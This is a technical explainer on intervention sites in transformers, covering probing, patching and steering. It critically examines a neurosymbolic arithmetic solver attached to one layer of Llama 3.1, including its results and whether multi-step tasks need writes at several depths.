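# Intervening in Transformers on Multi-Step Algorithms: One Layer or Several, and at What Depth

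## What an intervention site is, and what it means for one to be enough

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, passes text through a stack of similar layers. Between two layers, the network's whole working state is a set of vectors, each a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers with access to a model can read these vectors while it runs, overwrite them, or add results from outside the model. An intervention site is the place where they do this, specified by a layer, a position in the text, and a component of the layer. *PLOT* (2026), which presents a method for finding such sites, also includes the coordinates or features of the vector in the definition.

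Intervening at one site may work well for a one-step task but badly for a task with several steps, such as squaring a number and then taking a remainder. Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025) raised this possibility in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations*. They attached a symbolic solver to one layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, saw weaker results on such a task, and suggested writing the solution into the model at several depths.

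### The parts of a transformer

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or numbers. In Llama 3.1, a whole number of up to three digits is a single token. The model looks up a starting vector for the token at each position, and every layer then updates the vector at each position, which is called the hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states is a list of 4,096 numbers.

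A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Attention moves information between positions. To update a position, it computes weights for only that position and all earlier ones, then uses them to mix those positions' states from the previous layer. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

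Neither part replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there, so the state is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. At any one position, after the last layer L,

h_L = h_0 + f_1 + f_2 + … + f_L

where h_0 is the starting vector and f_n is what layer n adds, computed from the states that layer n−1 left at this position and the earlier ones. To choose the next token, the model takes h_L at the last position and multiplies it by a matrix with one set of weights per token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it yields one next token.

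The sum makes it possible to see what an intervention does. Suppose someone adds a vector v to the state after layer 17. The final state then changes by

v + (f_18′ − f_18) + … + (f_32′ − f_32)

where the primes mark what the later layers add now that their input is different. The vector itself travels straight to the output, and the remaining terms are the response of the fifteen layers above. Layers 1 to 17 have already run and cannot respond at all. Writing early therefore leaves more layers to work on the new information. It also leaves them more opportunity to bury it, and very early in the stack the last position has not yet gathered much from the rest of the prompt.

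### Four things to do with a hidden state

Probing reads a model's hidden states without changing them. A researcher collects hidden states from many prompts, labels each with a quantity of interest, and trains a small model, often a linear map, to predict the label from the state. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers following probing with a causal test, because a probe measures only how well the quantity can be predicted from the state.

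In ablation, the experimenter sets part of the model's state to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and checks whether the model performs worse. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call using the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the network.

Patching replaces part of the model's state with the matching part from a run on a different input, the donor. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the states from the Eiffel Tower run, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the state at one layer and position with the matching saved state. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that state carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts, and if nothing changes, the information was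 somewhere else.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that putting a good state into a spoiled run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting a spoiled state into a good run tests whether the good state was necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. If a component C needs two inputs, A and B, then spoiling A alone breaks C, but restoring A alone in a run where both are spoiled does nothing, because B is still wrong. Arithmetic on two numbers is an example. They also caution that a component patched in at layer N already reflects correct values from every layer below, so a late patch can restore an answer that was mostly computed much earlier.

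Steering adds a vector to the hidden state to change the model's behaviour. The vector may be the difference between two averages or the output of a separate trained network, so it need not come from a single run. The experimenter usually multiplies it by a strength chosen by trial and error.

### Three questions about 31 squared mod 45

"Mod" asks for the remainder after division. The square of 31 is 961, which is 21 times 45 with 16 left over, so the answer is 16. A person working on paper would write down 961, the intermediate result of the written-out algorithm. Giving a model this problem raises three questions, which papers on intervention do not always distinguish.

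Probes might recover 31 and 45, or 961, from a given layer's hidden state at the last position. That would show that the values are present in some accessible form, but not that the model uses them. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output.

An experimenter who already has the answer from a calculator or a solver, say 16, can write it into a layer and test whether the model outputs it. If it does, the layers above can carry a finished answer from that depth to the output. We can't learn from this anything about how the model would have found the answer, and a model that can't square numbers could pass.

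To test whether the model uses the square, an experimenter changes the square and leaves the rest alone. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the logic with a network that adds three numbers. The experimenter runs it on 1, 2, 3 but swaps in the x + y part from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the network first computes x + y and then adds z, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is not the right answer for either input. For the remainder problem, the replacement square comes from a donor run on 28 squared, which is 784. Dividing 784 by 45 leaves a remainder of 19, so a model that takes its remainder from the stored square should now output 19.

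The donor prompt has to be chosen carefully. If it is "28 squared mod 45", an output of 19 is weak evidence that the patch moved the intermediate value 784, because the donor's state may already hold the final answer, 19. The donor "28 squared mod 50" distinguishes these cases because its own answer is 34. An output of 34 means the patch moved a finished answer, while an output of 19 means it moved a value the model still had to reduce mod 45. That value could be 784, but it could also be 28, which the model then squared again. The donor "700 + 84" would rule this out, since it doesn't contain 28.

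Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, ran a test much like this last one on Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "what month is six months after August?" One way to answer is to count August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and wrap 14 round to 2, which is February. They took part of the hidden state at the last position of the prompt "6+8=" and inserted it into a months question at layer 18. The model tended to output February, and across all such swaps it gave the predicted month about as often as it answers months questions correctly without intervention. When they instead inserted a state from a months question into an addition prompt, the model output the sum before wrapping, here 14, in over 60% of trials (counting those where it output the sum plus 100).

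Layer 18 therefore holds a real intermediate result, one that appears in neither the question nor the answer, in a form that later layers use. Steering gave a compatible but weaker result. Feucht and colleagues changed the encoded sum directly, so that "four months after March" should give June instead of July. They had to scale up the altered features by a factor of ten before the outputs shifted as predicted. They also report that Llama 3.1 8B cannot do explicit modular arithmetic even for 7, 12 and 24, the cycle lengths it handles well for weekdays, months and hours, so one cannot assume that it treats 961 mod 45 the same way.

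### Two ways in which one site is trivially enough

If an experimenter replaces the hidden states at every position of one layer with those from a run on another prompt, the model will output exactly what it would have output on that other prompt. This holds at any layer, because everything above it depends only on those states and on fixed weights. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state this as a proposition in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* and test it on a small model, SmolLM2-135M. They took hidden states from a prompt asking for the capital of Australia and put them into a run on a prompt asking for the language spoken in France. At each of the model's 30 layers, the swap produced "Canberra", with output probabilities identical to those from the Australia prompt. A single layer is always enough in this sense, but this does not show where any step of a computation takes place.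 Swapping only the last position does not guarantee the same result, because attention in the layers above still draws on the original prompt at all the other positions.

An intervention after the last layer can also succeed trivially. Only the scoring matrix remains at that point, so overwriting the final state with a vector that scores highest for "16" produces "16". Some tokens could in principle be unreachable, because the vocabulary is much larger than the number of coordinates in the state, and a token whose weights lie inside the region spanned by the other tokens' weights can never score highest. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) reports such tokens in 13 of 150 models, all 13 of them translation systems, and the tokens were mostly rare and garbled. Overwriting the final state should therefore work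 for an ordinary number. The same vector would produce "16" after any prompt, because this intervention uses nothing that the layers below have computed.

Lower sites are also powerful when there are no limits on what can be written to them. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) describes training one input vector per text, with the model's weights frozen, until the model reproduced the text from that vector alone. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced texts of up to 1,568 tokens this way. If an intervention at one site fails to deliver a two-digit number, the site's capacity is evidently not the reason.

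Tests of the model's own algorithm have the same problem. They need a map showing which part of the hidden state corresponds to a quantity such as the square, and a complicated enough map does the computing itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map may be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They also got perfect scores on a swap test from language models with random, untrained weights, on a task about which of two people receives something. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) concludes from the theorem that with an unconstrained map, "every neural network implements every algorithm".

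The narrower question that remains open concerns a writer that acts at one layer, on one position or a few, and applies the same limited rule to every problem, such as one matrix that turns the digits of a solution into a vector. This writer cannot keep a separately tuned vector for each possible answer. It has to build the vectors for 16 and 19 from a shared part for the "1" in the tens place, and each sum has to work with whatever the model is computing at that layer. It also has to work on problems that were not in its training data. Only experiments can show whether one site is enough under these constraints, and at which layer.

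### Answers of more than one token

All of this concerns a single forward pass, which is enough to produce the answer 16. Llama 3.1 needs at least two tokens for a six-digit answer, and so at least two passes. Dhanraj and Eliasmith avoided this problem by reducing larger results modulo 1,000, so that every answer fitted into one token.

The difficulty is that an intervention may not change all the states that later tokens use. At each layer, as the formula in *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) makes explicit, attention uses the states of earlier positions from one layer below. Suppose an experimenter alters the state after layer 17 at the last position of the prompt, and the model outputs its first token. That token becomes a new position with its own pass through the layers. In layers 1 to 17 of this pass, attention uses the old position's unaltered states, and it uses the altered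 ones only from layer 18 upwards. Models normally store the keys and values, which are the quantities that attention needs from past positions. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) says that an edit persists only if it can affect a key or value that later steps will use. A vector forced in after the last layer affects none, so it influences the second token only through the first token, which is now part of the text.

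Scoring also has to change, or an intervention that gets only the first three digits right will count as a full success. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies models that read values off bar charts, scores a whole answer by summing the log-probability of each token given the correct tokens before it. It then takes the margin between two rival answers and reports the fraction of the gap between the donor's and recipient's margins that the patch closes, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the whole gap. The method is still lenient in one respect, because it supplies the correct earlier digits at every step, while a model generating freely must continue from the digits it has produced, even if they are wrong.

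## A symbolic solver attached to one layer of Llama 3.1

Dhanraj and Eliasmith attached a symbolic solver to Llama 3.1 8B. Within one forward pass, the solver reads an arithmetic problem from the hidden state at one position, solves it in ordinary Python code, and writes the answer back into the same state. It uses a single matrix to write every answer. They published the work as *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations* at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, in November 2025. "Neurosymbolic" systems combine neural networks with explicit rules.

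### The problems

Each problem applies one of ten operations to two random whole numbers, x and y, between 0 and 999. The operations are modulo (x mod y), multiplication, greatest common divisor (GCD), least common multiple (LCM), square modulo (x² mod y), addition, integer division, and three bitwise operations, which compare the two numbers digit by digit in binary. AND gives a 1 where both numbers have a 1, OR where at least one does, and XOR where exactly one does.

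Each prompt contains two solved problems followed by a question of the same kind. Multiplication and LCM results are taken mod 1000, and the system treats the modulus as part of the operation, so it never has to read a third number. Dhanraj and Eliasmith used 20,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. They left addition and integer division out of the training set to test whether the solver would hurt performance on tasks it has no rule for.

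### One problem, step by step

Take the question "What is 910 mod 213?", whose answer is 58. The model processes the prompt as usual up to layer 17 of 32. The system then takes the hidden state at the last position and multiplies it by a matrix called the encoder. The product is a symbolic vector of 2,048 numbers, from which the system retrieves the operation and the digits 9, 1, 0 and 2, 1, 3. The operation determines which Python function runs. That function receives 910 and 213 and returns 58. The system packs 58 into a new symbolic vector, and a second matrix, the decoder, converts this into a vector as long as a hidden state. The last step is to average that vector with the original hidden state:

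h_final = 0.5 · h_decoder + 0.5 · h_original

The remaining layers process this average and produce the next token. The written description places the reading just before layer 17 runs, while the pseudocode places it just after, so the exact site is uncertain by one layer.

For 31 squared mod 45, the function computes the square, 961, in Python and returns only the final answer, 16. The experiment therefore tests only whether the model can carry a finished answer to the output.

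The averaging is close to plain addition. Llama rescales the hidden state to a standard size before each attention or feed-forward block, so half the sum of two vectors gives the next block the same input as the whole sum would. However, whatever later layers add to the halved state has twice the relative weight it would have after plain addition. Dhanraj and Eliasmith compared averaging with one alternative, based on the same rescaling operation. Averaging scored higher on nine of the ten tasks, by as much as nine points on bitwise OR but by less than three on square modulo.

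### The algebra of the symbolic vector

The symbolic vector must hold six digits and an operation in a form that lets the system extract any one of them. Dhanraj and Eliasmith use a vector symbolic algebra called Holographic Reduced Representations. A vector symbolic algebra is a set of operations for packing labelled symbols into one vector and unpacking them. The method starts with a fixed vector for each digit, each place (ones, tens, hundreds), each operation and each of three labels (first number, second number, problem type).

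Bundling puts several vectors together by adding them. The sum remains similar to each of its parts, but it loses their order, since 8 + 4 + 2 would be the same vector for 842 and 248. Each digit therefore has to carry its place with it. Binding does this by combining two vectors into a third that resembles neither. The operation is circular convolution, written ⊛. For vectors of length d, entry i of the result is

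(x ⊛ y)_i = sum over j of x_j · y_k, where k = ((i − j) mod d) + 1

With d = 3, for example, the first entry is x_1·y_1 + x_2·y_3 + x_3·y_2.

Unbinding recovers one of the two vectors from the result. It uses the pseudo-inverse of the other, written †, which keeps the first entry and reverses the order of the rest:

y† = (y_1, y_d, y_(d−1), …, y_2)

If z = x ⊛ y, then y† ⊛ z is approximately x. For example, if y is (0, 1, 0), binding x to it gives (x_3, x_1, x_2), which is x rotated by one place. The pseudo-inverse y† is (0, 0, 1), and binding with it rotates the vector by two more places, which restores x. The recovery is exact here because y is unitary, meaning that all its frequency components have magnitude 1. For random vectors, it is generally only approximate.

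With these operations, the question "What is 842 mod 910?" takes shape in two stages. The digits of 842 go into one vector,

A = hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2

and those of 910 go into another,

B = hundreds ⊛ 9 + tens ⊛ 1 + ones ⊛ 0

Binding each number to its label, and the operation to the label for the problem type, then gives the whole question as a single sum:

x = n1 ⊛ A + n2 ⊛ B + problem_type ⊛ modulo

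Every name and every digit here stands for a vector. To find the hundreds digit of the second number, the system first unbinds n2:

n2† ⊛ x ≈ B + noise

The noise comes from the parts of x that had nothing to do with n2. They do not vanish, but they turn into vectors that resemble none of the symbols. The system then unbinds the place:

hundreds† ⊛ (n2† ⊛ x) ≈ 9 + more noise

It measures the result's similarity to each of the ten digit vectors by dot product and chooses the most similar digit, which is 9.

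This works because a space of 2,048 dimensions has room for a great many nearly unrelated vectors. Two random vectors of length one typically have a dot product of around 0.02, whereas a vector's dot product with itself is 1. Dhanraj and Eliasmith also describe building the digits' vectors from one another instead of choosing them all at random, with 3 as 1 ⊛ 1 ⊛ 1, so that the vectors reflect the order of the numbers. This requires a unitary vector for 1, which can be bound to itself repeatedly without some of its frequency components growing and others fading.

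The structure also explains why the encoder can be a single matrix. Binding is linear in one vector when the other is fixed, as the labels and places are, and addition is also linear. One matrix can therefore produce all of x if the hidden state already holds the digits and the operation in a linearly readable form. Dhanraj and Eliasmith conclude from the encoder's success that Llama keeps the two numbers and the operation somewhat separate, although this evidence comes from probing rather than a causal test.

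### When the solver stays out

Before running any Python, the system unbinds the problem type and compares the result with the eight operations from training. It intervenes only if the highest similarity exceeds 0.8. Otherwise the model continues unmodified.

Dhanraj and Eliasmith give the similarity scores for two questions. For "What is 920 mod 895?", modulo scored 1.03 and the other seven operations scored between −0.07 and 0.07. Chance overlap would produce about that spread in a vector made of seven bound pairs, so the encoder's output had very little noise on this question. For an integer division question, which has no matching operation, modulo again scored highest, but only 0.57, and multiplication scored 0.25. They chose the threshold from the distribution of such scores for trained and untrained tasks. They also tried questions on philosophy, history, science fiction and four other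 non-mathematical subjects, and none scored above 0.8.

### Training the decoder twice

Dhanraj and Eliasmith first trained the decoder to undo the encoder. They gave it the symbolic vectors that the encoder had produced from real prompts and penalised any difference between its output and the original hidden states. This taught the decoder to produce hidden states that describe problems, but in use it receives a vector for an answer, such as 58, and must produce a state that leads the model to output "58".

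They argue that writing its output directly into the model may disrupt whatever algorithm the model is running. The model's own state at layer 17 encodes the problem's inputs, and the layers above process states of that kind, so a state that represents the solution instead can interfere with those layers. To fix this, they trained the decoder for one more pass through the data, this time to raise the probability of the correct token at the model's output. The loss fell and accuracy rose during this fine-tuning.

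After fine-tuning, the decoder can write any vector that makes the upper layers produce the right token, even if the model would never reach that state by itself. It is limited because one matrix has to do this for all answers. In the pseudocode, the packed answer contains the number but not the operation, so the decoder writes the same vector for 16 after a square modulo question as after an XOR question. The averaged states for the two questions can differ only in the half that comes from the model's original state.

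### Why layer 17

To choose a layer, Dhanraj and Eliasmith trained encoders and decoders throughout the stack and measured their errors before any fine-tuning. The encoder's error is the distance between the symbolic vector it produces and the correct one. This error is high in the early layers, falls to a minimum at layer 17, and then rises. They attribute the high early error to missing context, since attention has not yet brought enough of the question to the last position. They suggest that the error rises later because the hidden state mixes earlier representations with intermediate computations, making the original problem less prominent. At layer 17, the system misread the ones digit in 0.49% of cases, the tens digit in 1.2% and the hundreds digit in 0.57%.

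The decoder's error, by contrast, rises steadily with depth. The researchers attribute this to hidden states becoming too complex for a linear map to reconstruct. Part of the rise may simply reflect the size of the hidden states, which tends to grow as each layer adds its output to them. Because the error is measured in absolute units, it would then grow even if the decoder captured the same share of each state.

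They chose layer 17 because the encoder's error is lowest there. That makes it the best layer for reading a problem, but not necessarily for writing an answer. The decoder's error curve doesn't identify the best layer for writing either, because it measures how well the decoder rebuilds a state that describes a problem. Finding that layer would mean fine-tuning a decoder at each layer and comparing how often the model then answers correctly. Dhanraj's master's thesis, *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models* (2025), describes the approach as "simply trying every layer and measuring the performance", but the layer-by-layer curves for this system show encoder and decoder errors, not correct answers. The files in *neurosymbolic-llm*, a public collection of the trained weights, also suggest that only one layer's decoder was fine-tuned. Judging by its size, the file of decoders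 before fine-tuning holds 33 matrices, enough for the starting vectors and all 32 layers, while the fine-tuned file holds one.

For simplicity, Dhanraj and Eliasmith used layer 17 for both the encoder and the decoder. They point out that the decoder could act at a different layer from the encoder, and that several decoders could write the same solution at several layers.

### Results on the 8B model

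They compared the system with three baselines. The plain model saw the same two solved examples and answered in one forward pass. The chain-of-thought model saw no examples and was told to explain its reasoning step by step before answering. The third used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a pair of small added matrices, at the same layer and with the same averaging.

The table gives the percentage of problems for which each method ranked the correct answer first. The last column gives the loss with the solver attached, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A loss of zero would mean the model always assigned the correct token a probability of 1.

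| Task | With solver (%) | Plain model (%) | Chain of thought (%) | LoRA (%) | Loss with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo | 98.7 | 53.5 | 69.7 | 51.5 | 0.093 |
| Multiplication | 95.6 | 1.1 | 25.3 | 4.5 | 0.314 |
| GCD | 94.2 | 62.6 | 93.2 | 74.5 | 0.205 |
| LCM | 87.3 | 2.5 | 10.8 | 2.0 | 1.051 |
| Square modulo | 58.9 | 7.0 | 32.7 | 5.5 | 2.818 |
| Bitwise AND | 91.2 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 0.755 |
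| Bitwise XOR | 99.4 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 0.094 |
| Bitwise OR | 97.6 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 | 0.093 |
| Addition (not in training) | 98.2 | 100.0 | 78.8 | 46.5 | 0.206 |
| Integer division (not in training) | 97.4 | 95.2 | 94.3 | 72.0 | 0.066 |

On the eight trained tasks, the average score rises from 17.6% for the plain model to 90.4% with the solver, so one write at one position of one layer is enough to deliver most answers on most of these tasks. The exception is square modulo, where the solver raises the score from 7.0% to 58.9%. That is higher than any baseline but still 28 points below the next weakest task. With about 200 of the 2,000 test problems per task, chance could move the 58.9% by some seven points either way, far less than the gap. On the square modulo problems it gets wrong, the model also gives the correct token a very low probability, about one in a thousand on a typical problem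 if these problems account for all of the task's loss.

Two of the plain model's better scores may reflect very little arithmetic. The chance that two large random whole numbers share no factor above 1 is 6/π², or about 61%, so a model that always answered 1 would score close to the plain model's 62.6% on GCD. Transformers can learn to do this. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) reports that a small model trained on the task with numbers written in base 31 answered 1 even when the true divisor was 64, 72 or 80. On modulo, the remainder is x itself whenever x is smaller than y, as in 842 mod 910, and this is true of half of all random pairs. A model that always repeated the first number would therefore score about 50%, and the plain model scored 53.5%. The scores alone do not show that Llama uses either shortcut, but they give little reason to think it has a working procedure for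 these tasks.

The LoRA baseline had to learn the arithmetic in one pass through the training problems, whereas the solver had correct Python functions and an encoder and decoder already trained for 1,000 passes. The comparison shows what a calculator adds but is weak evidence about the limits of fine-tuning. The chain-of-thought baseline came within a point of the solver on GCD but did worse than the plain model on XOR and addition. Dhanraj and Eliasmith found the model misreading a digit of 601, converting 513 to binary incorrectly, and, in one addition problem, continuing to ever higher decimal places without giving an answer.

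The paper's headline figure, 15.4 times more problems solved than with chain of thought or LoRA, is the average of the ratios for each task. Tasks where a baseline scored almost nothing raise this average a lot. On XOR, for instance, the solver method scored 99.4% and a baseline scored 1.1%, a ratio of 90.

The untrained tasks test the 0.8 threshold. If the solver never intervened on addition or integer division, the model's answers to the same questions would be identical with and without it. The scores differ slightly, at 98.2% against 100% on addition and 97.4% against 95.2% on integer division. Either the solver sometimes intervened when it should not have, or the two conditions used different random questions.

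### Results on the 1B model

Dhanraj and Eliasmith repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and about an eighth as many parameters as the larger model. Judging by the file names in *neurosymbolic-llm*, the symbolic vectors for this model had 1,024 numbers, half as many as for the larger one. The encoder's error was lowest in layers 12 to 15, proportionally much later than layer 17 of the larger model's 32. Dhanraj and Eliasmith do not say at which layer they intervened in the smaller model.

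| Task | Plain 1B model (%) | With solver (%) | Loss with solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo | 28 | 91 | 0.947 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 88 | 1.190 |
| GCD | 49 | 83 | 0.538 |
| LCM | 1 | 70 | 2.327 |
| Square modulo | 5 | 83 | 1.804 |
| Bitwise AND | 0 | 90 | 1.053 |
| Bitwise XOR | 4 | 79 | 2.034 |
| Bitwise OR | 3 | 67 | 2.156 |
| Addition (not in training) | 70 | 74 | 0.653 |
| Integer division (not in training) | 81 | 80 | 0.643 |
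| Average | 24.3 | 80.5 | 1.35 |

The method also works on the smaller model, though most scores are lower than on the 8B model. Square modulo is the only trained task that improves, rising 24 points to 83%, the same score as GCD on the smaller model. Bitwise OR, which was among the strongest trained tasks on the 8B model, is the weakest on the smaller one. Any explanation of square modulo's poor result on the 8B model has to account for its higher score on the smaller one.

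### The authors' explanations for the weaker tasks

Dhanraj and Eliasmith offer two possible reasons for the 8B model's lower scores on LCM and square modulo. One is that these tasks may be harder to steer with a single decoder that writes the solution into a single layer. They suggest that the tasks require a more complex algorithm within the model's forward pass, and describe square modulo as needing two-hop reasoning, in which the model must find one result and then use it to find another. They propose that several decoders might help by inserting the solution at different stages of the forward pass, so that it better matches what the model is computing at each stage.

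Their other explanation is that the encoder sometimes misreads a digit. The Python function then correctly solves a different problem, and the decoder pushes the model towards a wrong answer. They report that the encoder never mistook one trained operation for another, so such errors come from the digits. The digit error rates they report are all below 2%, but these are averages over all the problem types. They do not measure how much of the shortfall on square modulo comes from reading and how much from writing. *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2026) describes a later system that addresses the reading errors with an encoder that takes in the hidden states of several positions.

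## The argument that harder algorithms need several sites

The idea that several decoders might raise the 8B model's scores on LCM and square modulo rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Misread digits are not the main cause of the weak scores on LCM and square modulo.
2. The model's own computation on such tasks runs in stages at different depths.
3. A solution written at one depth is disturbed or missed by stages at other depths.
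4. Writing the solution at several depths should therefore help.

This is a reconstruction. Dhanraj and Eliasmith never list these steps, and they offer several decoders as something to try, not as a conclusion.

### How many failures come from misread digits

If the encoder's digit errors at layer 17 (0.49%, 1.2% and 0.57%) are independent, the chance of reading all three digits of a number correctly is

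0.9951 × 0.988 × 0.9943 ≈ 0.978

If the encoder reads both numbers equally well and its errors on them are independent, it gets all six digits right with probability 0.978², or about 0.956, so around 4.4% of problems would contain a misread digit. Even if the errors are not independent, that share cannot exceed 4.5%, the sum of the six digits' error rates.

With the solver attached, the model fails on 41.1% of square modulo problems and 12.7% of LCM problems. If misreadings were equally common in every task, they would explain about a tenth of the failures on square modulo and a third of those on LCM.

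The encoder must misread digits less often than average in XOR problems and more often in some others. Changing one of the two numbers in an XOR problem almost always changes the result, so a misread digit should almost always lead to a wrong answer. At the average rate of misreading, the XOR score could hardly exceed 96%, but it was 99.4%.

If all the misreadings in the eight trained tasks fell on square modulo, they would affect up to 8 × 4.5% = 36% of its problems, almost enough to explain every failure. Such a concentration is unlikely, but the low average error rates do not rule out a milder one. A count of misread digits for each task would show whether the misreadings are concentrated in square modulo.

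The losses are weak evidence that the solver misreads digits on the square modulo problems that the solver system fails. If the solver writes the right answer and the later layers fail to use it, the correct token should be at least as probable as in the plain model. If the solver misreads a digit, it pushes the model towards a wrong number, and the correct token should become less probable. Assuming that failed problems account for all of the loss, the correct token's probability on those problems is about one in a thousand with the solver and about one in 230 in the plain model, which has a loss of 5.054 and fails on 93% of problems. The lower probability with the solver fits misreading, although later layers could also push the model towards a wrong number by garbling a correct answer.

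An earlier run is evidence against misreading as the cause of the square modulo failures. In the first version of their paper, Dhanraj and Eliasmith reported error rates of 1.0%, 2.0% and 1.5% for the ones, tens and hundreds digits. By the calculation above, about 8.7% of problems would have contained a misread digit, twice the later figure. Yet the system scored higher on square modulo in that run, at 65.3% compared with 58.9% in the later one. The difference may be chance, but halving the average misreading rate did not raise this score. The bitwise OR score did rise, from 86.9% to 97.6%. Misreading could still explain the square modulo failures if the encoder improved on other tasks but not on this one.

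### Scores that do not follow complexity

Scores on the 8B model do not fall as the algorithm gets longer, though they should if long algorithms are hard to steer from one layer. The usual way to find an LCM is to find the greatest common divisor, multiply the two numbers and divide, and here the system must also reduce the result mod 1000. That is longer than squaring and taking one remainder, but LCM scored 87.3% and square modulo 58.9%. Bitwise OR also takes several steps. In discussing chain-of-thought errors, Dhanraj and Eliasmith say the model has to convert both numbers to binary, combine them and convert the result back. OR scored 97.6%, and XOR, which needs the same conversions, scored 99.4%.

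On the 1B model, square modulo reached 83%, LCM 70% and bitwise OR 67%. This model's scores are all whole percentages, which would fit 100 test problems per task. With so few problems, chance could move each score by eight or nine points, but it is unlikely to account for the 16 points between square modulo and OR. The smaller model's result on square modulo is also hard to attribute to a simpler computation that interferes less with the solver, because the plain 1B model scores 5% on the task and the plain 8B model 7%, so neither has much of a working algorithm to disturb.

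Misread digits could explain all the failures on the 1B model. Dhanraj's thesis reports digit error rates under 5% for this model. If the rate were 5% per digit, about 26% of problems would contain a misread digit, which is more than the average of 19% of problems that the system fails in the trained tasks.

### A better reader, with one write site at layer 2

The most direct evidence on misreading comes from a later system, described in the thesis and the 2026 workshop paper. Its encoder is a small four-layer transformer that takes in the hidden states of every position in the prompt, but the system still writes to the last position at one layer.

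Dhanraj compared the two encoders on a harder version of the dataset, with only 1,000 rows and several wordings for each kind of question. For example, a square modulo problem might appear as "Compute {x} squared modulo {y}" or as a formula. Dhanraj used each encoder at the layer where it made the smallest errors on problems held out from training, which was layer 17 for the linear encoder and layer 2 for the transformer encoder. At layer 2, the states at the number tokens have changed little from their starting vectors, so an encoder that can look at those positions can probably read the digits easily.

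The last column of the table gives the smallest number of test problems that would produce all three percentages in the row.

| Task | Transformer encoder, layer 2 (%) | Linear encoder, layer 17 (%) | Plain model (%) | Fewest test problems that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo | 87.0 | 69.6 | 50.0 | 46 |
| Multiplication | 100.0 | 23.8 | 4.8 | 21 |
| GCD | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.1 | 26 |
| LCM | 100.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 | 29 |
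| Square modulo | 100.0 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 12 |
| Bitwise AND | 100.0 | 43.8 | 3.1 | 32 |
| Bitwise XOR | 100.0 | 75.0 | 7.5 | 40 |
| Bitwise OR | 76.9 | 46.2 | 7.7 | 13 |
| Addition (not in training) | 100.0 | 95.7 | 100.0 | 23 |
| Integer division (not in training) | 66.7 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 36 |

LCM and square modulo, the two tasks that prompted the suggestion of several decoders, both reach 100% with a single write. The linear encoder did badly on this dataset because it misread an average of 0.59 digits out of three, against 0.032 for the transformer encoder. Its digit accuracy was also lower on square modulo, addition and integer division than on the other tasks, and of these only square modulo was in the training set. Dhanraj blames this for the 8.3% score. The same kind of encoder may therefore also have misread square modulo problems more often than others in the main experiment. The average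 error rates could not rule out this clustering.

The test sets appear to be tiny. The square modulo scores are consistent with 12 correct answers out of 12 for the transformer encoder and 1 out of 12 for the linear encoder. A system with a true success rate of 58.9% would get 12 out of 12 only about twice in a thousand attempts, so the improvement over the main experiment is probably real. But a system with a true rate of 78% would get 12 out of 12 one time in twenty, so the result does not establish near-perfect performance.

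The integer division row also raises a doubt about the scoring. When the model ranks a wrong token first, the correct token's probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. If the score were the percentage of cases where the correct token ranked first, a score of 66.7% would imply an average loss of at least 0.23, but Dhanraj reports 0.108. The score therefore seems to measure something else, at least for this task.

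In the workshop paper, Dhanraj and Eliasmith give the same averages over the ten tasks, 93.1% for the transformer encoder and 53.6% for the linear one. They add tests with four- and six-digit numbers, where the transformer encoder also performs better.

The system answers only 87.0% of modulo problems correctly, even though the transformer encoder's accuracy on them is over 99%, so misreading alone is a poor explanation for the errors. In the thesis, Dhanraj suggests that the model's algorithm for modulo may be hard to steer by changing one position at one layer. Dhanraj also proposes placing decoders at several layers, all fed the same solution vector, but did not build this design because training the extra parts would have taken more computing power.

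The gap is smaller than it looks, because the 99% is an accuracy per digit. At exactly 99%, about 6% of problems, or nearly three out of 46, would contain a misread digit. The score of 87.0% is consistent with six failures out of 46. Even if every misreading led to a wrong answer, misreading alone would produce six or more failures only about one time in twenty. Something else therefore probably causes some of the failures, but this conclusion rests on a handful of problems.

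Modulo is also the wrong task to support the argument, because it needs only one division, while square modulo needs a squaring and then the same division. If a single write at layer 2 works poorly on modulo because of the model's own algorithm, it should work at least as poorly on square modulo. Only modulo and bitwise OR fell short, and the bitwise OR score is consistent with three failures out of 13.

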